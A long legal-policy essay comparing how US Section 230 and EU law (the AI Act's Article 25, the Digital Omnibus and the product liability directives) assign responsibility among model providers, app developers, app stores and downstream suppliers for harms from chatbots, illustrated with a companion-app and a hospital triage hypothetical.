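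That last step is the most vulnerable. A store could avoid almost any duty to inspect apps by giving up the business that creates the duty, and calling this an alternative to inspection seems odd. Davila acknowledged that another court might have decided differently, and he sent the question to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) argues that a ruling for the stores would give them an immunity that other payment processors lack. The companies respond that brokering the purchases is publishing, and that liability would require them to monitor the apps.

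Even without immunity, the companies defeated much of the case. Many state gambling laws let a player recover losses only from the "winner" of a bet, which excludes anyone who risked no money on it. Davila dismissed every such claim against Apple and most of those against Google and Meta, along with the federal racketeering claims. Consumer protection claims outside California survived.

The payment theory would not help most parents of a child harmed by a chatbot. It works because gambling law can make the payment itself illegal. Selling a chatbot subscription is generally lawful, so a parent would have to challenge the store's decision to list the app or let the child download it. That claim is closer to the promotion theory that failed.

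Plaintiffs may also be able to sue an app store over what it says about itself. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), about a fraudulent cryptocurrency app, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a negligence claim but not claims over Apple's own statements about its store's safety. Those claims failed because the plaintiffs had not pleaded them in enough detail. However, Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed, under Section 230, claims that Google falsely advertised its store as safe while allowing crypto-scam apps. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their claims.

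### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

For generative AI, the dispute is mainly about the third part of the test. A forum's owner did not write the lies its users post, but when a chatbot invents a lie, it's hard to name an author other than the company that built the chatbot. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) concludes that, with possible exceptions, Section 230 will not protect a company from liability for new content its AI generates. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, similarly argues that ChatGPT is at least a co-creator of its output.

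Jess Miers, a lawyer who defends the immunity, argues the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She contends that a model depends on other people's information because it learns from text that others wrote and produces nothing until a user enters a prompt. Courts have generally protected search engines, which also assemble previews from other people's pages and predict what users will type. The statute covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, or "reorganize" it.

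This argument is fairly strong for a chatbot that quotes a web page, but weak for one that makes something up. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) cites the work of the legal scholar Eugene Volokh against the claim that a model merely remixes existing material. Even if every word of a libel comes from the dictionary, whoever arranges the words into a new accusation has created it. (Baughman's firm represents a plaintiff suing Google over its chatbot.) Immunity would also fit poorly with the purpose of Section 230, which excuses the host but leaves the original speaker liable. An invented accusation has no earlier speaker, so immunity for the company could leave the victim with nobody to sue except, perhaps, the user who typed the question.

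Cox and Wyden sided with the sceptics in 2023, telling the Washington Post that the law they wrote does not protect generative AI's output. Their view doesn't bind courts, which must interpret the text Congress enacted. Justice Neil Gorsuch took the same position as Cox and Wyden during the *Gonzalez* argument. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, he observed that AI can write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content.

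The clearest rulings so far concern advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day as *Suddeth*, investors alleged that Meta's software had generated text and images for a stock scam. The scammers supplied the idea, but Seeborg wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta", and refused immunity. The cases differed because Meta had allegedly helped write the advertisements in *Bouck* but only distributed those in *Suddeth*. Using AI does not by itself forfeit the immunity, however. Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X*, in which a court protected X's moderation decisions even though they involved AI.

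The *Bouck* investors' success lasted less than three months. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case because a federal statute bars certain state-law class actions over false statements that induce people to buy securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities statute. In July another judge dismissed two related cases for the same reason.

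Chatbot companies often don't rely on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the first disputes centred on ordinary legal doctrines instead. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company's early defence was free speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage. These cases don't settle how an appeals court would apply Section 230 to a chatbot. However, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes trial courts as increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases under Section 230.

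### The same answer at three layers

Suppose the companion chatbot from the first section sends the twelve-year-old a sexual message, and her parents sue all the companies involved.

The model provider has the weakest claim to immunity, because its model composed the message. It could argue that the app developer wrote the character and that the child's messages prompted the reply, but this doesn't help much, because a company responsible only "in part" for content is still an information content provider. Its position would be stronger if the user had deliberately got around its safeguards, which a child answering a flirtatious character has not done. Reason quotes Miers as saying that liability is hard to justify when a user gets around safeguards, and Goldman as suggesting that the law might treat user and model as co-creators of a new kind.

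The app developer could have a better claim to immunity than the model provider. If the developer only passes on messages from a model it didn't build, the model provider is arguably "another information content provider" and the developer resembles a host. VikiViki, which runs on other companies' models, might try this defence. But few companion apps are so passive. A developer who writes a character's personality and instructs the model to flirt has probably contributed materially to a sexual message, much as Roommates.com did with its questions. The emails Seewa AI sent to bring back inactive users would be even harder to attribute to someone else. A bare interface to another company's model has the best case for immunity, though it also does the least to protect a child. A developer who adds safety instructions shouldn't lose immunity for that alone, because the test in *Roommates.com*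 is whether the developer contributed to the unlawfulness.

The app store has the strongest claim to immunity of the three, at least for listing the app. It didn't write the message, and the developer supplied the app and its age rating. The parents have a better argument that the store knew the child's age, knew the app was for adults and allowed the download anyway. Blocking the download would not require the store to read any conversations, so a duty to block it might pass the monitoring half of the *Calise* test. The store would reply that deciding who may receive an app is itself a publishing decision. Both arguments are reasonable, and the casino appeal may not resolve them.

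A company can be both a host and an author. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, discusses X, which spreads users' viral fakes and also invites users to ask its chatbot, Grok, whether they are real. Section 230 may protect only the first activity. A case about images may test this sooner. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

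*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* questions whether a model that runs on the user's own device, without online access, is an interactive computer service. If it isn't, a phone maker that builds such a model into its operating system would fail the first part of the test for Section 230 immunity, which internet companies almost always pass.

### Cost, care and repeal

Defenders of Section 230 value it mainly for ending lawsuits early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually* (2026) argues that early dismissal of groundless cases is the key to the law. A small forum might eventually win a defamation case on other grounds, but it could run out of money first. A host that fears liability will remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones, because it loses little by deleting a stranger's post. There was some evidence of this in 2018, when Congress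 passed the sex-trafficking exception and Craigslist closed its entire personals section rather than take the risk.

An August 2026 decision weakened the protection against litigation costs. Meta had tried to appeal immediately when a trial court refused to dismiss parts of a large group of cases over social media addiction. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion for a Ninth Circuit panel, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction. A company that loses a Section 230 motion must now generally wait until judgment to appeal. The casino appeal was an exception because Davila certified the question for immediate appeal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the decision makes early dismissal harder for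 services of every size.

The main criticism of the immunity is that it removes a host's legal incentive to take care, under *Zeran* even when the host knows about the harm and could prevent it at little cost. Advertisers and users may still demand moderation, but that did little to help Herrick. Justice Clarence Thomas also criticized courts in 2020 and 2024 for reading the law more broadly than its text supports.

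Both sides have a good case about forums, but the defence is weaker for chatbots. A forum that deletes too much silences other people, whereas a model provider whose filter is too strict mainly makes its own product worse. Its customers will complain, so it already has a reason not to filter too much. An app store is closer to a forum in the number of products it carries, but it reviews apps before listing them and often takes a share of their sales. That makes it harder to sympathise with a claim that it can't be expected to check them.

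Members of Congress have proposed narrowing or repealing the immunity. A June 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would remove it for claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI, but keep the immunity for good-faith moderation. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, would remove it for claims about child sexual abuse material. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed repealing Section 230 altogether, after a two-year delay.

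The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would probably change little for a model provider, which already has a weak claim to immunity. It would matter more to an app developer that passes on output from another company's model, because offering the chatbot would count as using or providing generative AI no matter who built the model. An app store could still argue that it provides only the app.

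## The EU AI Act: how the provider's duties move along the value chain, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns roles before any harm occurs, whereas American courts applying Section 230 decide afterward which company wrote the offending words. The Act gives most of the duties for a risky AI system to one company, the provider, and lists the events that make another company the provider instead. When one of those events occurs, the first company is released from most of its duties for that system.

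### A law for finished products

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal followed EU product safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy has to show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it. It gave the maker's role to the AI system's provider, the company whose name is on the system. Most of the duties concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The organisation using the system, now called the deployer, mainly had to follow the provider's instructions.

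Under the 2021 text, a system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk. This suits software with one purpose, such as a tool for ranking applicants, because the company that sells it knows what it is for and can test it on real applications and measure its errors. But a company that makes a large language model need not choose its purpose, so it could release a general model and say that it had made nothing high-risk. The provider would be whoever later gave the model a high-risk purpose, and that company would have to account for training data it had never seen.

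In late 2021, a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the burden on the company that added the risky purpose. By December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the Council instead wanted general-purpose systems to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves, unless their providers had in good faith excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion would fail if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models".

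The final Act gave general-purpose models their own chapter. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes this as a shift from earlier drafts that addressed only end uses. The Act also kept an exception for providers that rule out high-risk use, but dropped the Council's good-faith condition.

### Providers and deployers

Article 16 lists what the provider of a high-risk system must do. Before selling the system, the provider has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. Either the provider or an outside body then checks the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also used on electrical goods, and registers many kinds of system in an EU database.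 If the system later breaks the rules, the provider has to fix or withdraw it.

Article 26 gives the deployer lighter duties. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant, and stop using the system if it poses a risk.

The Act assigns duties to more than one layer. A hospital that ignores the provider's instructions breaks its own duty, however careful the provider has been. But the hospital's duties depend on the provider's work to be effective, because if the instructions omit a known weakness, the hospital's staff have no reason to watch for it.

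### Article 25, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text, including amendments from July 2026. Under paragraph 1, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- (a) puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- (b) substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
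- (c) changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Only the rebranding rule in (a) mentions contracts. It lets two companies agree that the original maker will keep the obligations even though the product carries the other company's name. Neither (b) nor (c) has such a clause, so a company that gives a chatbot a high-risk purpose can't use a contract to stop being its provider, even if it obtains a private promise of compensation.

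A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether retraining the system each year on recent applications, or adjusting the scoring weights in a vendor-supplied menu, would count as one.

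How soon a customer becomes a provider depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. They can assess a system for a wide range of jobs and settings and keep responsibility for more of what customers do with it, or they can assess it narrowly, which takes less work and makes customers providers sooner.

Paragraph 2 releases the original provider, which "shall no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system". But the company is still the provider of the unmodified product it sells to everyone else. The release also applies only "for the purposes of this Regulation", so liability law determines who must compensate an injured person.

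In return, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. These duties do not apply if the original provider has made clear that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one.

Read literally, this exception cancels all of paragraph 2, including the release. That probably makes little difference, because the exception only makes sense for a system that wasn't high-risk to begin with, and the maker of such a system had no high-risk duties to be released from.

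Paragraph 3 covers AI safety components inside regulated products. If a lift manufacturer buys an AI safety component and sells the lift under its own name, the manufacturer is the component's provider under the Act.

Paragraph 4 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except when they publish general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the rule would work for an open model that anyone can download without contacting the developer, since there may be nobody to sign the agreement with.

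Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets and intellectual property. It gives an original provider some grounds to argue about how much it must hand over.

### What stays with the model provider

The duties in Article 53 stay with the provider of a general-purpose model when somebody else builds a high-risk system on top of it. That provider must keep technical documentation for the regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Providers of models in that category must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

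A company that retrains somebody else's model might become a model provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Commission published the guidelines two weeks before these duties began to apply in August 2025. It uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as an indication of significance. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

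That threshold is very high. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a hospital supplier trains it further on 100 million tokens of medical notes. Each token takes roughly the same compute, so the supplier uses about one 150,000th as much compute as the developer. It would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took, fixed thresholds apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A modifier above the threshold normally has to document only its own changes, but if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for that category.

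Compute is easy to count, which helps a small company work out whether it has a provider's duties. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a little extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a review of the risks that the modification creates or increases. One of their examples is a model whose further training omitted psychological warning signs, so that it gives harmful advice to suicidal users. A modifier could cause that failure with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the Commission's approach, the modifier would almost certainly not become a model provider, although it might still be the provider of a high-risk system if the system's purpose were on the Act's list.

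Under the guidelines, a developer can also shift the provider's role by clearly excluding the EU market in its licence. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

### A chatbot becomes a triage tool

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells a chatbot based on it for office work, such as drafting letters and summarising documents. A hospital software firm connects to the chatbot through an API and instructs it to read a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and rank the patients by urgency. The firm does no training of its own, and sells the result to an emergency department under its own name.

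Before the supplier's change, the chatbot company is the provider of both a general-purpose model and a system that isn't high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. By giving the chatbot this purpose, the supplier becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if it makes no technical change to the system. The hospital is the deployer. The chatbot company is still responsible under the Act for its office chatbot and its model, but it isn't the provider of the triage tool. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a prewritten prompt to turn a general chat system into a recruiting tool.

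The supplier now has to produce a risk management file, technical documentation, instructions for the hospital and a declaration of conformity. It can do much of this alone, for instance by running the tool on old patient records and comparing its rankings with what doctors decided. But it can't see inside the model, so it may not know that the model gives different answers when the same symptoms are listed in a different order, or that the chatbot company plans to replace the model next month. Article 25(2) requires the chatbot company to disclose any such weakness it knows of, supply the relevant technical documentation and allow targeted testing. Article 53 separately entitles the supplier to basic information about the model.

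Suppose the chatbot's terms of use contain one more sentence: "Customers may not use this service for any purpose that the AI Act classifies as high-risk."

| | Terms silent on high-risk use | Terms forbid high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the triage tool | Supplier | Supplier |
| Documentation, failure modes and test access under Article 25(2) | Chatbot company must provide them | No duty |
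| Written agreement under Article 25(4) | Required | No exception in the text, but Schnurr finds the position unclear |
| Information about the model under Article 53 | Chatbot company must provide it | Chatbot company must provide it |

The sentence doesn't change who is responsible for the triage tool, but it takes away much of the help the responsible company was supposed to get. It also puts the supplier in breach of contract, so the chatbot company could cut off the service.

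A supplier that starts with the bare model, without the chatbot around it, also becomes the provider, because it has built a new system and sold it under its own name. Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply, since it concerns changes to an existing AI system and a model on its own isn't one. The new system had no earlier provider, so Article 25(2) doesn't apply either, and the supplier has to rely on Article 53 and the written agreement.

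### When a prohibition counts

The chatbot company has a second reason to add the sentence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, would classify a general-purpose system as itself high-risk if the company presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. The chatbot company would then have all the duties in Article 16 before any hospital supplier became involved.

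A prohibition alone isn't enough, however, if the company's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes the forbidden use. A chatbot company that bans medical triage in its terms but features a busy emergency department in its advertising would get no protection from the ban. This restores some of what the Council's good-faith condition would have done in 2022. But the guidelines aren't binding, and this passage covers how to classify a system, not when a prohibition ends the duty to cooperate.

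Under the draft guidelines and Article 25(2), if a company selling a general chatbot leaves high-risk uses open, the chatbot probably counts as high-risk. If the company clearly excludes those uses, it probably owes no cooperation to anyone who ignores the exclusion. The duty to cooperate with someone who turns a system that isn't high-risk into one that is would then apply mainly to products with a narrow stated purpose and no ban on changing it. That group may be small, and it leaves out most of the large chatbots that people are likely to adapt.

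Still, there is a decent argument for the exception. A general chatbot has too many possible uses for its maker to document them all, and it seems unfair to make a company assist with a use it has forbidden. A supplier that can't get the documents may also be unable to complete its conformity assessment, and without that it can't lawfully sell the triage tool. It would have to find a model provider willing to permit and support medical use. On this view, the prohibition protects patients by steering suppliers towards companies that will cooperate.

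I find this persuasive only where the prohibition has some effect.

If a company forbids triage in its terms but sees traffic from emergency departments every night and keeps charging for it, it still benefits from the exception, even though the ban hasn't stopped the use. Schnurr asks whether a company should also need technical safeguards to back up its terms, a question Article 25 doesn't address.

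### Is there always a provider?

The natural reply to worries that Article 25 leaves no one responsible is that it releases one provider only when another has taken its place. Teichmann gives some support to this view, writing that the Act attaches duties to "whichever entity effectively controls the AI's introduction" into the market. The reply is correct for the triage tool, because the hospital and the regulator both know which company to ask for the documentation, and that company can't point to the chatbot company as the real provider.

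But a named provider may not be able to carry out its duties. The triage tool's supplier has them because it chose the purpose, while the chatbot company has most of the knowledge about the model. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider what it has done, so the chatbot company may not know about the tool, and in that case it can't warn the supplier about a failure mode.

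The reply is weakest when a use develops gradually. Suppose a hospital gives all its staff a general chatbot. Nurses first use it to shorten their notes, then to compare patients, and eventually to suggest who should be seen first, though nobody has decided to build a triage tool. If this changes the chatbot's intended purpose, the hospital has become a provider without noticing. If it doesn't, nobody has the duties of a high-risk provider for the triage. Schnurr discusses similar cases in recruitment and university teaching, and warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which sell such systems. The warning is reasonable, but a high threshold leaves patients without the checks that the Act requires for triage.

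Article 25(1)(c) is harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It assigns the provider's duties to a party that modifies a system's purpose. But an agent with access to a hospital's records might start ranking patients as a step in a larger task, and in that case there may be no such party.

Harm can also arise from the way two systems interact, even when each has a provider. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives estimates unlike those in its own tests, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The update was within the first vendor's plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification,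 and nobody has changed the second system. Under the Act, both vendors are providers, and each can say that its own product passed.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a way to sort out some of these disputes. If the model provider keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run the same input through both that copy and the modified version. A failure that appears only in the modified version probably comes from the modification. This comparison would help more with a retrained model than with the two hospital systems, where the fault lies in how they fit together.

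CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, observes that the Act "barely contemplates" the platforms that host large numbers of models, although they could help monitor risks and pass on information. Like app stores, the companies that run these platforms can see many products but have little responsibility for any of them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

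The Omnibus made the duties between suppliers stricter, although its purpose was simplification. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to model providers and punish breaches. Both changes became law. Article 25(4) now includes AI models in its list of things whose suppliers must make a written agreement, so a company that provides a bare model to the triage supplier can no longer argue that models fall outside the list. Article 25(2) now specifies the documentation, warnings and test access that an original provider must give, where the old text had only a general duty to help.

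Breaches of either paragraph can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Act's list of breaches that carry this fine previously left out Article 25.

The Omnibus kept the exception for companies that forbid high-risk use and broadened its wording a little. The old version freed such a company from the obligation "to hand over the documentation", and the new one also expressly frees it from the obligation to cooperate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* shows the two versions side by side. A supplier might once have argued that it could still ask for help other than documents, but that argument is now much weaker. The same paragraph that increased the consequences of refusing to cooperate therefore also confirmed the easiest way to avoid the duty, which is to forbid high-risk use.

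The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. When an outside supplier makes a triage tool, national regulators still supervise the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool fails, each authority may have only some of the relevant documents.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban divides responsibility in another way. A provider breaks it if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, and a deployer's misuse doesn't excuse a provider that left out the safeguards.

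The most immediate change is a delay to the rules for Annex III systems, including triage tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A triage tool may fall into both groups, because software that guides treatment is often a medical device. The Omnibus requires a tool in both groups to follow the medical-device assessment procedure, but doesn't expressly specify which date applies to it.

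Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so in December 2026 the model provider already has its duties under Article 53, but the supplier doesn't yet have the duties of a high-risk provider, and the chatbot company doesn't yet have to help the supplier. Some suppliers may avoid those duties for longer. If a tool is lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply, its supplier can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A supplier to private hospitals has no such deadline, so it has a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even if they would make the tool rank patients more safely.

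## European liability law: a withdrawn directive and a new product law, 2022 to 2026

Suppose the triage tool ranks a stroke patient as a minor case because the nurse listed the symptoms in an unusual order. The patient waits four hours and never fully recovers, at a cost of €600,000 in care and lost earnings. Even once the AI Act's rules for such tools apply, a supplier that broke them would face only a fine, and none of that money would go to the patient. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, has complained about this problem.

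The patient needs liability law, which offers two main kinds of claim. In a fault claim, governed mostly by national law, the patient must prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act as a guide to what a careful company does. In a product liability claim, which EU law has provided for since 1985, the patient must prove that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed reforming both kinds of claim, but only the product liability reform became law.

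### The directive that failed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered fault-based claims. It kept each country's definition of fault but changed the rules of proof, because a victim may know that a computer made the decision but be unable to find out why.

A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the victim had a plausible claim and the company had refused to hand it over. If a defendant disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed it had breached its duty of care.

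The proposal also contained a presumption that the supplier's breach of duty had influenced the ranking, which is the hardest link to prove because it lies inside the model. To rely on it, the patient would have had to show that the supplier breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, for instance by selling a tool less accurate than the AI Act requires, and prove that the ranking led to the injury. It would also have had to be reasonably likely that the breach influenced the ranking. The supplier could have rebutted the presumption.

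The proposal would have helped the patient less against the chatbot company. Its disclosure rule followed the AI Act's division of roles, covering only the high-risk system's provider, anyone with a provider's duties under the Act, and the user. The chatbot company is none of these for the triage tool. The patient could still have sued it for negligence, and might have benefited from the presumption, but would have had no right under the proposal to see its documents.

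In 2020 Parliament had asked for more than the Commission later proposed. Its resolution, by Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called it disproportionate. Businesses, particularly smaller ones, were more supportive of easier rules of proof.

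By 2025 the main objection to the proposed AI liability directive was that it was unnecessary. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports industry's view that the revised product law already covered the problem. National governments had shown little interest, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and in May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature.

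The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025), Voss blames industry lobbying. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

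Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Voss argued that dropping it would lead to fragmentation. Virkkunen had a point, since the proposal let countries adopt rules more favourable to victims. But it would have set a common minimum, and without it the 27 EU countries keep their own rules of proof for fault claims.

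Parliament took up the argument again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her reply is a poor answer for the stroke patient. The Commission's answer was better because it also pointed to the revised product law.

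### The new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

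Several companies may be liable for the same defect:

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, even if the cause is a component it bought from someone else and built in |
| Component maker | Its component is defective and made the product defective |
| Company that substantially modifies a product | It did so outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the result |
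| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online platform | The same as for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |

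An app store is unlikely to be liable under this list unless it makes the app itself. It normally shows the developer's name, so few customers would think the store had supplied a companion chatbot. The rule on importers may not help claimants much either, because a foreign developer who sells subscriptions directly to Europeans may not have an importer. A family with a good claim could then have nobody to sue except a company on another continent.

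### The patient's claim

The supplier is easier to hold liable. It built the triage tool and sold it under its own name, so it is the manufacturer and is liable for any defect, however careful it was. It also can't owe less by arguing that a nurse should have noticed the mistake, because under the directive a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

The chatbot company is probably a component maker, since the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the supplier is the triage tool's only provider, and a chatbot company that forbids high-risk use doesn't have to help it. The directive contains no such exemption, so the chatbot company's responsibility becomes an open question again. A court would ask what safety people were entitled to expect from the chatbot, given its reasonably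 foreseeable uses. A ban on medical use might persuade the court that nobody was entitled to expect safe triage from an office chatbot. But the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the company knew that emergency departments were using its chatbot every night, the ban would probably do little to protect it.

The chatbot company's best defence is that the tool's design caused the defect. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. This defence is strong if the supplier's prompt made the ranking depend on the order of the symptoms. It is much weaker if the unmodified chatbot has the same flaw when it summarises ordinary documents. Hacker and Holweg's proposed comparison of base and modified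 models would be useful evidence.

Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act by substantially modifying a system should automatically become a new manufacturer under the directive. The directive lets such a modifier escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect, and lets the original manufacturer escape by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. So the supplier might blame the chatbot it left untouched, while the chatbot company might say that its product was safe until somebody used it to rank patients. The supplier's argument should fail because it is liable as the maker of its own product, whether or not it modified anyone else's. If the chatbot company controls the model's updates, it remains liable for defects they introduce, even years after the first sale.

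To prove the defect, the patient can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

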